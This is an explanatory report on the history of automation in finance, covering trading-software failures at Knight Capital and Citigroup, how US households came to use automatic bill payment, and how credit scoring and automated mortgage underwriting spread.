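Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the eighth server started filling orders without counting the shares already filled. Knight's staff saw positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the router. In one attempt to fix the problem,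 they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

Over 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

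Anyone with authority to disconnect the router could have ended the failure in the first few minutes, but Knight had no written instructions on when to do so. A second technician could have prevented it by checking the eighth server.

The SEC's market access rule, which should have limited the damage, already existed. The SEC had proposed it in January 2010, before the flash crash, because some brokers were letting customers send unchecked orders to exchanges under the broker's name. It adopted the rule that November, and most of it applied from July 2011. Brokers must have automated controls that reject orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

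Knight's controls checked orders before they reached its router, so they missed problems in the orders the router sent out. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. A smaller accident in October 2011 had already cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, when one of its desks quoted prices from leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others had similar gaps.

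Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule lets trading programs decide on orders but requires a second program that can block those orders before they reach the market. Knight merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, in July 2013, so the business passed from one automated trader to another.

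### 2 May 2022: Citigroup's mistyped order

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a Citigroup error that began with a trader at the bank's London business. On a British bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks. Because a data feed was down, the screen used -1 as the price of a unit and showed a value of -58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale.

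At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders were allowed to override. Hard blocks, which traders could not override, removed $248 billion of the order. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion and gave the rest to an algorithm that began spreading the sales over the whole day, aiming for the day's volume-weighted average price. Meanwhile, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. At 9:07 the trader noticed the wrong position on a risk screen, traced it to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. By then the software had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. During the sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell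 just over 4% in five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two monitoring teams could have stopped the order sooner. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, which would have stopped the whole order, but the London business had never installed one. In March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, Citigroup also relaxed a control that suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 5%. It raised the limit to 15% and didn't review it until after the accident.

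A person had approved this order twice, which did little good. The slicing algorithm limited the damage because it sold gradually, leaving time to cancel it.

Within two weeks Citigroup had installed a hard block at $4 billion per basket, cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5% control. These changes reduced what the trader could approve and let software block more orders. The UK already had rules on algorithmic trading, so regulators responded by enforcing them. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms, fined it a further £33.9 million, in its first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024). The Authority treated the failings as worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018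 (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### Adoption before and after

In 2007 and 2008, trading algorithms did badly for firms that buy and sell on behalf of pension funds and other institutions. Most of the algorithms relied on patterns in past prices, which included nothing like the swings of the financial crisis. Institutions moved some of their trading to other methods, then returned to algorithms within a year, after brokers had redesigned the programs, according to Greenwich survey results reported by Hedgeweek. This is the best-documented case of software failure reducing adoption, and the table compares it with the two later accidents for which there are figures.

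| Event | Earlier share | Later share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms perform badly, 2007–08 | 17% (2007–08) | 23% (2008–09) | US share trading by institutions that use algorithms (Greenwich) |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 61% (2009) | 51% (2012) | US share volume, high-frequency (TABB) |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | 51% (2012) | About 55% (2016) | US share volume, high-frequency (TABB, then Congressional Research Service) |

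Cost is a likely reason institutions returned so quickly in 2009. They paid about 4 cents a share to have a human broker handle an order, compared with 1.6 cents for electronic orders they sent directly to the market. The difference is $720 on an order for 30,000 shares.

Of the three events, only the flash crash was followed by a fall in the later figure, and that fall may have begun before the crash. *Hedge fund trading volume rises as algorithms become more popular*, an article based on TABB's research, reports that hedge funds and traditional fund managers accounted for 25% of US share volume in December 2008 and almost a third in early 2010. The combined share of all other traders, including high-frequency firms, was therefore shrinking before the crash in May 2010. This is only indirect evidence that high-frequency firms' share was shrinking, because the other traders also included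 banks and private investors.

Market conditions better explain the drop after 2009. High-frequency firms earn more when prices swing more, because there are more trades and wider gaps between buying and selling prices, while their servers and data lines cost the same as in calm markets. The VIX, a measure of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, averaged about 31 in 2009 and 18 in 2012. Over the same period, average US volume fell from nearly 10 billion shares a day to about 6.4 billion. Based on TABB's percentages, high-frequency firms' trading fell from about 6 billion shares a day to 3.3 billion, and it would have fallen to 3.9 billion even if they had kept their 61% share of the market. The industry's estimated profits also collapsed over those years, which fits this explanation.

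Institutions used algorithms more after the flash crash instead of going back to human brokers, which suggests that the crash didn't turn people against automation in general. Greenwich estimated that institutions that used algorithms themselves did 23% of their trading with them in 2009, and that such algorithms handled nearly 40% of institutional investors' orders by early 2026. The two figures don't cover quite the same group, but the increase is too large to come from that difference alone. The period includes the flash crash and the Knight and Citigroup incidents.

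The evidence is thinner for 1987, but that crash is in one way a better test, because computerised trading was still young. High-frequency trading had roughly reached its ceiling by 2009, so the flash crash had little growth left to slow. After the 1987 crash, portfolio insurance lost most of its customers because the product itself had failed. Its formula assumed that a fund could always sell at close to the last price, which was impossible when so many funds tried to sell together. But investors kept using the technology behind it. Program trading as a whole grew to roughly a tenth of NYSE volume by 1989 and about half by 2004, though the exchange's count overstates these shares because it adds purchases and sales together.

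This evidence can rule out a large and lasting retreat from automated trading, but not a small delay. Estimates of high-frequency trading's share for 2009 alone range from 40% to 73%, so an accident could have held adoption back by two or three percentage points without anyone being able to detect it. There is also no consistent European series for comparing adoption before and after Citigroup's 2022 error. Knight and Citigroup bore most of the direct losses from their own mistakes, so other trading firms had good reason to check their software but little reason to stop using it.

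### India and China limit who may automate

American and British rules let almost any firm automate its trading as long as somebody checks the orders. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring more firms that trade futures by algorithm to register with it, but it withdrew the plan in 2020. China and India require registration for automated trading.

On 19 February 2024, the programs of Lingjun, a Chinese fund manager that trades by computer model, sold about 2.57 billion yuan ($360 million) of shares in the first minute of trading, while the market was falling. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges suspended Lingjun's trading for three days. New national rules followed, taking effect that October, and investors must now report their accounts, funding, strategies and software before they start trading by program. Under the exchanges' detailed rules, in force since July 2025, an account counts as high-frequency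 if it sends or cancels 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. These accounts must report more and can face higher fees.

The number of high-frequency trading accounts in China was already falling before the rules took effect. The securities regulator counted about 1,600 in mid-2024, down more than 20% since the start of the year. Program traders as a whole still accounted for about 29% of the value of share trading. Official pressure seems to have reduced the number of fast traders, which the American accidents did not do, though the number of accounts doesn't measure how much the remaining ones trade.

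India's rules mainly concern private investors. Institutions had used algorithms there since 2008, with approval from the exchanges. Private investors later began connecting their own or purchased programs to their brokers' systems, and exchanges couldn't distinguish these programs' orders from those people had typed. The market regulator, SEBI, published new rules in February 2025 and phased them in through April 2026. The framework requires exchanges to approve the algorithms that brokers offer and every automated order to carry an identifying tag. Anyone selling an algorithm whose logic the customer can't see also needs a research analyst's licence.

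In India, investors who write their own trading programs must register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second. Below that speed, a household can let a program trade its savings without anyone approving any of the orders.

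## Why did automatic bill payment take decades to reach half of American households?

Paying the same few companies every month is a far simpler job for software than trading shares, and American banks had a network that could do it by the early 1970s. Yet households automated their bills much more slowly than trading firms automated their orders. In 1995 about a fifth of US households paid any bill automatically, and the share passed half only between 2010 and 2013.

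### How an automatic payment travels

Suppose a homeowner sets up autopay for a $1,600 mortgage payment on the first of each month. She gives the mortgage company her account number and a standing authorisation, and the company passes the details to a payment processor. Each month the processor puts her payment in a file with thousands of others and sends the file to its own bank. That bank forwards it to an operator of the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most direct transfers between US bank accounts. The operator sends each instruction to the customer's bank, and the homeowner's bank takes $1,600 from her account.

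The homeowner's bank normally has no copy of her authorisation and doesn't check that one exists. It relies on a promise from the bank that sent the instruction.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits the risk to the customer. The law and the regulation that implements it set the rules on advance notice and stop orders. They also protect customers after the money has gone, as Anguelov, Hilgert and Hogarth explain in *U.S. Consumers and Electronic Banking, 1995–2003*. A customer has 60 days to report a mistake after the bank sends the statement that shows it. The bank generally has ten business days to resolve the complaint. It can take up to 45 days, but then it must put the disputed money back in her account while it investigates. A customer who misses the deadline can lose any further unauthorised payments that leave the account before she reports the problem.

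The Act bars lenders from requiring autopay, but they can still offer borrowers a discount for using it. The US government takes a quarter of a percentage point off the interest rate on federal student loans for borrowers who use autopay, which saves about $75 a year on a $30,000 debt. The rules on wages are looser, and federal law lets employers require direct deposit as long as workers can choose the bank. Congress wrote the Act with billers, lenders and employers in mind, and how it applies to an AI agent that pays on a customer's behalf is a newer question.

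### British and American beginnings

Britain started first. Alastair Hanton, who worked at the consumer-goods company Unilever, devised direct debit in 1964 as a cheaper way to collect money from ice-cream sellers. British banks set up a shared computer centre in 1968, and billers could then send it payment requests in bulk.

The US automated clearing house grew out of worries in the 1960s that cheque volumes would soar (Klee, 2006, *Families' Use of Payment Instruments During a Decade of Change*). Californian banks opened the first one in 1972, and regional associations formed a national body, now called Nacha, two years later. Companies and banks wanted these systems because they cut the cost of collecting and processing payments. Bill payers hadn't asked for them, and most Americans kept paying as before for a long time. Cheques still made up 85.7% of non-cash retail payments in 1979.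 Twenty years later, *Paying Electronic Bills Electronically* (Radecki and Wenninger, 1999) still described households paying most of their regular bills from home by cheque.

### The household figures

The best record of autopay use in American households is the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, conducted every three years. *Changes in the Use of Electronic Means of Payment* (Bednar and Mester, 2015) tabulates the results from 1995 to 2013. The figures below are percentages of US households. "Low income" means less than half the median household income, and "upper income" means more than 120% of it.

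| Year | Autopay, all | Autopay, low income | Autopay, upper income | Direct deposit, all | Debit card, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 21.8 | 9.7 | 32.1 | 46.7 | 17.6 |
| 1998 | 36.0 | 17.1 | 49.3 | 60.5 | 33.8 |
| 2001 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 55.2 | 67.3 | 47.0 |
| 2004 | 47.4 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 59.3 |
| 2007 | 45.5 | 23.8 | 61.6 | 74.9 | 67.0 |
| 2010 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 62.5 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| 2013 | 53.4 | 34.1 | 68.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 |

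Autopay use rose 14 percentage points in the first three years and only 17 in the next fifteen. It fell two points between 2004 and 2007, though that may be noise.

A household with one automatic payment, such as a gym membership, counted as using autopay just as much as one that had automated every bill. *Who Uses Electronic Banking?* (Kennickell and Kwast, 1997) reports that interviewers asked whether people had any payments that went directly from their accounts without a cheque. Bills charged automatically to a credit card probably didn't count, since the question was about accounts.

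Here too, the share depends on which households are counted. In the 1995 survey, 21.8% of all households used autopay, compared with about 24% of those that dealt with a financial institution and 25% of those with a bank account. The differences between surveys are larger. Among households with accounts, 40% used autopay in the Federal Reserve's 1998 survey, compared with 31% in a University of Michigan survey a year later.

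Bednar and Mester's series on the share of households using automatic bill payment ends in 2013, and the later figures measure the share of bills paid automatically. *Consumer Payment Choice for Bill Payments*, a 2020 paper by Greene and Stavins, used diaries that 2,793 American adults kept for three days each in October 2017. About 25% of the bills they recorded were automatic. This doesn't imply that autopay had declined since 2013, because if half of households put half their bills on autopay, about a quarter of all bills would be automatic.

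The newest figures are for payments rather than households. The ACH network carried 11.4 billion internet payments in 2025, up 6.1% in a year, according to Nacha's *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026). Nacha's *1Q 2026 ACH Network Volume Totals 8.9 Billion* (2026) reports 5.4% growth in the first quarter of 2026. These totals include autopay, bills that people paid one at a time, and transfers between people's own accounts, so they don't show how the share of households using autopay has changed.

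Direct deposit was well ahead of autopay throughout. In 2013, 82.6% of all households used it, as did 93.9% of households headed by someone over 60. This was partly because a system that only deposits money can't empty the account. People also had less choice about direct deposit. Employers could insist on it, and in the late 1990s the US Treasury campaigned to move federal payments, including pensions, off paper cheques.

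Debit cards are a closer comparison because they also take money directly out of a bank account, although the customer approves each payment as she makes it. In 1995 fewer households used debit cards than autopay, but by 2013 debit cards led by 27 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because people mostly use the cards for shopping, and the number of card terminals in US shops grew from about 530,000 in 1995 to 3.64 million in 2001, according to figures Klee cites. Still, the spread of debit cards makes general distrust of electronic money an unlikely explanation for autopay's slow growth.

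### Why households held back

A person who writes a cheque decides when the money leaves, which matters most to people who run short before payday. A worker might have $150 in her account on a Wednesday, with a $180 phone bill due that day and a $900 pay cheque arriving on Friday. If she pays by hand, she can wait two days. With autopay, the payment may bounce or overdraw her account, and her bank may charge a fee.

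Paying a bill late usually costs nothing. In the diaries Greene and Stavins studied, people paid about 15% of bills late, and only a fifth of those late payments, or about 3% of all bills, led to a fee.

The evidence on income fits this explanation well. In 2013 low-income households were about half as likely to use autopay as upper-income ones, and their rate of use had only just passed that of upper-income households in 1995. In the 2017 diaries people with household incomes under $25,000 paid 16% of their bills automatically, compared with 36% for those between $75,000 and $100,000. Much of the gap remained when Greene and Stavins compared people of similar age and education paying similar bills. People were also more likely to automate mortgage and insurance payments, which stay the same from month to month, than utility, medical and credit card bills, which vary.

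Differences by age also suggest that unfamiliar technology was not the main obstacle. In 2013, 92% of households headed by someone under 30 used a debit card, compared with 67% of those headed by someone over 60. But only 44% of the younger households used autopay, compared with 53% of the older ones. Older people tend to have steadier incomes and more savings, and they move house less often, which may explain why more of them used autopay.

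Some of the reluctance was about control. In *Why do consumers pay bills electronically?* (2000), Mantel used a survey of 1,300 people who paid their household's bills to estimate how each attitude changed the odds of paying bills electronically, holding income, age and many other traits fixed. Disliking the idea of someone else automatically withdrawing money had one of the clearest effects, cutting the odds by about a fifth for each step up the survey's scale. Wanting to control when a bill is paid cut them by about a tenth per step. This second result was only marginally significant, but it was stronger when Mantel looked separately at mortgage, telephone and utility bills.

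Mantel compared the decision not to pay electronically to buying cheap insurance against payment problems. His data have a serious limitation, though, because the survey didn't separate autopay from bills people paid themselves through online banking. This may be why people who cared most about being able to stop a payment were slightly more likely to pay electronically.

Fear of mistakes may have kept autopay use lower, but it can't explain why use grew, because the fear hardly changed. In the Michigan survey, which Anguelov and colleagues analysed, 50% of people with accounts agreed in 1999 that mistakes were harder to correct in electronic banking than in ordinary banking, and 49% agreed in 2003. Over the same four years, the share of these households using autopay rose from 31% to 46%. In 2003, 62% of people with the most confidence in the security of electronic banking used autopay,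 compared with 28% of those with the least. These figures don't show which came first, since using autopay may have made people more confident.

Lack of awareness seems a weaker explanation. By 2003, 82% of the people who didn't use autopay knew that their bank offered it.

The gains for the payer were also small. Around 2000, putting a bill on autopay saved an American a 33-cent stamp and a few minutes a month. The biller saved more, as some estimates put the cost of processing a paper bill at $1.25. In Mantel's survey, wanting to save time or avoid late penalties did not distinguish users from non-users. People who said they would switch for a 5% discount had nearly twice the odds of already paying electronically. But 5% off a $100 bill is $5, four times what the paper bill cost to process, so few companies had reason to offer that much. Some payees also slowed adoption. Tenants in the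 2017 diaries still made about half of their rent payments with cash, cheques or money orders, and many landlords accepted nothing else.

Irregular income and the wish to choose the payment date are the best-supported explanations, because they fit the differences by income, age and type of bill. They don't explain why growth was so quick from 1995 to 1998, when household finances weren't changing that fast. A plausible reason is that more billers began offering the service, but the household surveys can't show this.

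### The Direct Debit Guarantee

Direct debit became more widespread in Britain, where around nine in ten adults have at least one, according to industry figures from recent years. The American figure is a share of households, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Banks and building societies in the British scheme offer the Direct Debit Guarantee. If the amount or date of a payment will change, the biller must tell the customer in advance, normally by ten working days. The customer can cancel at any time through the bank. If the biller or the bank makes a mistake, the customer's bank must refund the full amount immediately. It then recovers the money from the biller if the biller was at fault. There is no deadline for claiming. An American has 60 days to report the same kind of mistake and may have to wait for an investigation, so the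 Guarantee deals more directly with the fear that mistakes will be hard to put right.

British billers also give customers a better reason to sign up. In October 2024 the regulator's cap on energy bills for a typical home was £1,717 a year if it paid by direct debit and £1,829 if it paid on receipt of a bill, a difference of £112, which is far more than the cost of a year's stamps.

Britain therefore offered both better protection and a larger reward, so comparing it with America can't show how much each mattered. Mantel's conclusions suggest, though, that both would have helped in America. He expected many more people to pay electronically if companies got better at correcting errors, guaranteed their service and allowed partial payments.

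### April 2021: $2.3 billion of mortgage payments by mistake

On 23 April 2021, contractors for ACI Worldwide, a US payment processor, were testing Speedpay, a bill-payment system that ACI had been running for less than two months. ACI's policy was to test with made-up customer data, but the contractors used real records from Mr. Cooper, a company that collected payments on more than four million mortgages. Nobody checked the files, and nothing separated the test system from the live one. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), ACI sent its bank 1,431,377 requests to take money from customers and 1,444 to pay money in, worth over $2.3 billion. The bank didn't know the files were part of a test and passed them on.

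The requests reached the accounts of 478,568 borrowers, averaging three requests and about $4,800 per account. At one bank, more than 60,000 accounts showed a total of over $330 million in wrongful withdrawals by Saturday morning, according to the CFPB, and about 7,300 customers saw their available balance fall by more than $10,000. ACI found out on Saturday, when Mr. Cooper passed on its customers' complaints. ACI sent files to reverse the payments, and the original payments and the reversals all settled on Monday.

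These borrowers had agreed to monthly payments or to a single one, but not to the payments made that Friday. They had the right to stop a payment but couldn't use it because they had no warning. Their own banks treated each request as genuine, so only a check at ACI or its bank could have protected them in time.

The amount borrowers lost is in dispute. According to the CFPB's order, many paid fees for overdrawn accounts or insufficient funds. National Mortgage News' *CFPB fines ACI Worldwide $25 million for mortgage servicing error* reports that Mr. Cooper counted roughly 100 borrowers with insufficient-funds fees. ACI Worldwide, which settled without admitting wrongdoing, said it had acted quickly to prevent any loss to consumers. It paid the CFPB a $25 million penalty in June 2023. State authorities added $20 million that October, as CSBS's *State Regulators Settle with ACI Payments, Inc.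 for Unauthorized Transactions* (2023) reports. The two sums come to about $94 for each account involved.

There is no sign that Americans turned away from autopay after the accident. Nacha's *ACH Network Volume and Value Statistics*, which run to 2023, show consumer bill payments and similar withdrawals still climbing. This is weak evidence, partly because the totals include payments that people start themselves, and partly because the accident was too small to show up in national figures. Even if every affected account had belonged to a different household and all of them had given up autopay for good, the share of the country's roughly 130 million households using it would have dropped by less than half a percentage point. A survey of Mr. Cooper's customers before and after the accident would have been a better test.

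### Paying without looking

Errors like ACI's are rare. A more ordinary drawback of autopay is that customers who no longer have to act on a bill may stop reading it and then pay less attention to how much they use. Economists call this a loss of salience.

Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested this idea by examining whether customers of Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, used more electricity after they enrolled in autopay. The billing records ran from 1994 to 2010, which made it possible to compare the same customer's use before and after enrolment. This matters because wealthier households with bigger homes may be keener on autopay, and they use more electricity anyway.

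Greene and Stavins quote the study as finding that homes on autopay used about 4% more electricity. ECD Online's *Consumers use more energy if they don't see the bill* gives increases of up to 6% for homes and 8% for businesses. The extra power cost Santee Cooper's residential customers an estimated $1.6 million in 2010. If customers nationwide behaved the same way, they would use an extra 15.8 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 1.5 million American homes use in a year.

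For a household with a $120 monthly bill, a 4% increase is $4.80 a month, or about $58 a year. The stamps it no longer needed would have cost about $5 in 2010. The household's real loss is less than $58 because the extra money bought warmer or cooler rooms, but it would presumably have used less if it had been watching the price.

Greene and Stavins dispute the result. They argue that people with higher incomes both sign up for autopay more often and spend more on their bills, which would produce the same pattern even if autopay made no one less attentive. In their diaries, automatic bills were smaller on average than other bills, $222 against $256, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their objection is a fair warning about simple comparisons of users and non-users, but the diaries are a poor test of Sexton's claim. They cover three days per person and mix mortgages, phone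 bills and loan payments, so they can't show whether anyone's electricity use rose after enrolling. Comparing a household with its own past also removes the effect of steady differences in income. It doesn't remove the effect of a pay rise or a new baby at about the time of enrolment, which could account for part of the 4%. Sexton's estimate is the better evidence on electricity, but it comes from one utility in one state.

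As a partial remedy, Sexton suggested making customers open an e-mail or text message and click to approve each monthly payment. They would see the amount and still save the stamp, but a household that forgot to click would pay late.

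## How did lenders come to let software approve loans?

Banks began widely using software to approve loans in the 1970s, starting with small loans made in large numbers, and moved on to mortgages in the 1990s. The banks were lending their own money, and they could wait years to learn whether a loan was sound.

### Credit scoring and card authorisation

In the 1950s an American who wanted a loan usually had to persuade a loan officer, who weighed the applicant's job, references and manner. Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, thought records of past loans would be a better guide. In 1958 their firm, Fair, Isaac and Company, sold its first scoring system to American Investments, a finance company. The firm had offered to explain the idea to 50 of the country's largest lenders, and only one had replied.

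Credit scoring gives each applicant a single number for their chance of falling behind or defaulting relative to other borrowers, as Feldman (1997) explains in *Credit scoring and small business loans*. To build a scorecard, a statistician takes a lender's old loans, notes which ones went bad and estimates how strongly each fact on the application form predicted it. A common formula is:

ln(p / (1 - p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...

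Here p is the probability that the borrower repays, each x is a fact such as years in the present job, and each b is a weight estimated from the old loans. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. The statistician then converts the weights into points, which a clerk can add up on paper.

Many lenders set the scale so that 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. If a score of 200 means 10 good borrowers for every bad one, then 220 means 20 and 240 means 40. A lender that earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on each one that isn't needs 20 good borrowers per bad one to break even, so it should turn down anyone below 220. Once managers have chosen that cut-off, a clerk or a computer can apply it without using any judgment.

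Credit cards needed quicker approvals because every purchase is a small loan. In the early 1970s, a shop assistant had to telephone for approval if a purchase was above a set amount. In 1973 the bank association that later became Visa switched on a national computer system for these requests, which cut the wait from several minutes to under one. A bank's computer could then check whether the customer had reported the card stolen and whether the purchase was within the credit limit. People still set the limit, but they no longer had to review each purchase within it.

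American law soon set rules for lending by formula. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the Act, a scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" only if the lender builds it from data on both good and bad credit risks, checks it by accepted statistical methods and rechecks it from time to time. A sound system may use an applicant's age, as long as age doesn't count against anyone aged 62 or over. A loan officer who relies on judgement has much less room to consider age.

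The Act also entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, and a lender can't just tell them their score was too low. Scorecards make this fairly easy, because the lender can list the answers that lost the applicant the most points. American Banker's *Scoring puts up higher numbers* includes help with fair-lending law among the benefits of scoring for banks.

### Small-business loans

*What's the point of credit scoring?* (Mester, 1997) described scoring as already common in consumer lending and starting to reach small firms. Most large banks had held back until then because they assumed a formula couldn't compare a dental practice with a bakery, and because small firms' paperwork came in too many forms to feed into a formula. Then analysts found that the owner's personal credit history predicted very well whether the firm would repay, so a bank could score the business largely by scoring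 its owner.

When the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed the largest US banks in early 1998, about three in five of the 99 that replied were using credit scoring for small-business loans. Some let the score decide an application, while others had a loan officer consider it along with other information. *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending* (Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley, 2001) linked scoring to an 8.4% increase in the share of a large bank's portfolio that went to small firms, or about $4 billion per bank. Scoring may not have caused the extra lending, since banks that wanted more small-business customers had the most reason to adopt it.

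Most banks that used scores continued to have people approve loans, and the FDIC's survey found that automatic approval was still rare in 2022.

### Copying the underwriter or learning from the loans

US mortgage lenders often sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages, so they have to follow those companies' standards. Before the 1990s, the standards were mostly maximum values. Monthly debt payments, for example, were normally limited to about 36% of the borrower's income. According to Zhao's *Underwriting*, breaking just one of these "knock-out rules" could disqualify a loan. In practice, human underwriters had some discretion when an application was weak on one measure and strong on the others.

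Countrywide, one of the largest lenders, tried to put that discretion into code. It had run short of qualified underwriters during a refinancing boom, and in 1991 it began building CLUES, a program whose rules came from observing expert underwriters at work. By 1993 Countrywide was using it on a large scale. The company wanted each employee to handle more loans and wasn't trying to change who could get one. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, released in 1995, similarly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules at first.

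Few mortgages default, and those that do often default years after approval, so an underwriter sees too few defaults to learn how much a high debt ratio matters or whether a large down payment makes up for it. This was a problem for programs that copied underwriters, and by 1995 people in the industry were questioning the programs' accuracy.

Freddie Mac studied records of how past loans had turned out and found that the down payment and the borrower's credit history predicted default well. Its models relied heavily on the FICO score, a general credit score that Fair, Isaac had launched in 1989. The ratio of debt payments to income added little to the predictions of such models, according to *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018). This is probably because people tend to default after losing a job or falling ill, when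 the ratio on the day they applied hardly matters.

A one-page worksheet that Freddie Mac produced in the mid-1990s shows the trade-offs. The underwriter added or subtracted risk units for each feature of a loan, and a total of 15 or less passed. For example, a borrower who puts down 10% and has debt payments above half of her income gets 30 units for the debt, but her FICO score of over 790 takes off 16. Her total of 14 passes, although she is far over the old 36% limit. Another borrower with the same down payment and modest debts fails because his FICO score of 640 adds 17 units.

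Freddie Mac tested the worksheet after its inspectors came to doubt the quality of about 1,000 mortgages it had bought. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours. Human underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Each method passed about half of the loans, but not the same half. Over the first three years, loans the worksheet had failed fell 30 days behind nine times as often as those it had passed, and ended in foreclosure almost three times as often. Loans the underwriters had passed did no better than those they had failed.

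Later Freddie Mac ran two versions of Loan Prospector, the software that grew out of this work, on the same group of loans. The 1995 version disagreed with the human reviewers on 48% of them, and the loans it accepted became seriously overdue at only about a fifth of the average rate for the group. By 2000 Freddie Mac had loosened the software's standards enough that it accepted 87% of the loans, compared with 52% for the reviewers, and those loans still performed better than the ones the reviewers accepted. Freddie Mac had a product to sell, and the loans came from a programme for lower-income buyers, so the gap may not be as wide for mortgages in general. Still, the gap is large and helps to explain why the company was willing to commit money based on the software's decisions.

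### What an "accept" committed

Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector commercially in February 1995, and its first users were the nine lenders that had tested it, according to American Banker's *Freddie Rolls Out High-Tech Underwriting System*. The program returned one of two answers for most ordinary loans. "Accept" meant Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" sent the application to a human underwriter, who could still find it eligible, so the software couldn't reject a loan on its own.

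An "accept" committed Freddie Mac's money, and the program acted alone within limits the company had set beforehand. The lender received only a recommendation. Some lenders ran every application through one of the systems and had people review only those it didn't accept. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* quotes Freddie Mac as saying that most applications passed, and a mortgage company's president as saying that an evaluation came back in four minutes.

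Countrywide's vice chairman, Angelo Mozilo, was the most vocal critic of the new systems. He and other executives thought Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae were using the systems to take business from mortgage banks.

### From 9% to 60% of Fannie Mae's purchases

*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) compiles usage figures from the two companies' annual reports. Each figure is a share of the mortgages the company bought that year.

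| Year | Fannie Mae, through Desktop Underwriter | Freddie Mac, through Loan Prospector |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Desktop Underwriter's share rose from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling in about four years, far faster than autopay spread among households. Company representatives often gave trade magazines higher figures. Freddie Mac said during 1999 that more than 75% of its purchases went through Loan Prospector, but its annual report put the share at 50%.

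Cost held lenders back at first. In November 1995, an approval through Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector cost about $400, on top of training and equipment. Freddie Mac claimed the system cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan, so a lender at the lower end of that range would have lost money on it. One lender told a trade magazine that it loved the system but still didn't find it cost-effective. The software also connected poorly with the programs lenders used for the rest of their paperwork.

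The two companies' rivalry added to the expense. Freddie Mac wouldn't accept a decision from Desktop Underwriter, and Fannie Mae wouldn't accept one from Loan Prospector, so a lender that wanted to compare their offers had to run the loan twice and pay twice. Most lenders that adopted a system chose the one from the company they already sold to. Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60% of its business to Fannie Mae, picked Desktop Underwriter and said running both was impractical.

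Then interest rates fell, and in 1998 homeowners rushed to replace their mortgages with cheaper ones. In earlier refinancing booms, lenders had to hire underwriters in a hurry, but this time those with automated underwriting could handle the extra work without many new staff. Use of the software kept growing after the boom. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Underwriting Hits Milestone at Freddie Mac* reports that Loan Prospector needed six years to process its first 10 million loans and only 17 months to process the next 10 million, or about four times as many loans a month. Software also spread to loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that serves many first-time buyers. Lenders underwrote 29.9% of these loans automatically in 2000, and officials expected 40% in 2001, according to Inside Mortgage Finance.

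Freddie Mac had expected usage to settle at 80% to 85% of the loans it bought. One reason it stopped near 60% is that both companies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had put through other systems. The 60% figure therefore covers only the two companies' own systems, and automated underwriting as a whole went further. Among larger community banks, reported use of the two systems was around 85% in 2004. In 2023 lenders used them for about two-thirds of all new US mortgages, including those the two companies never bought.

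### Larger loans and higher house prices

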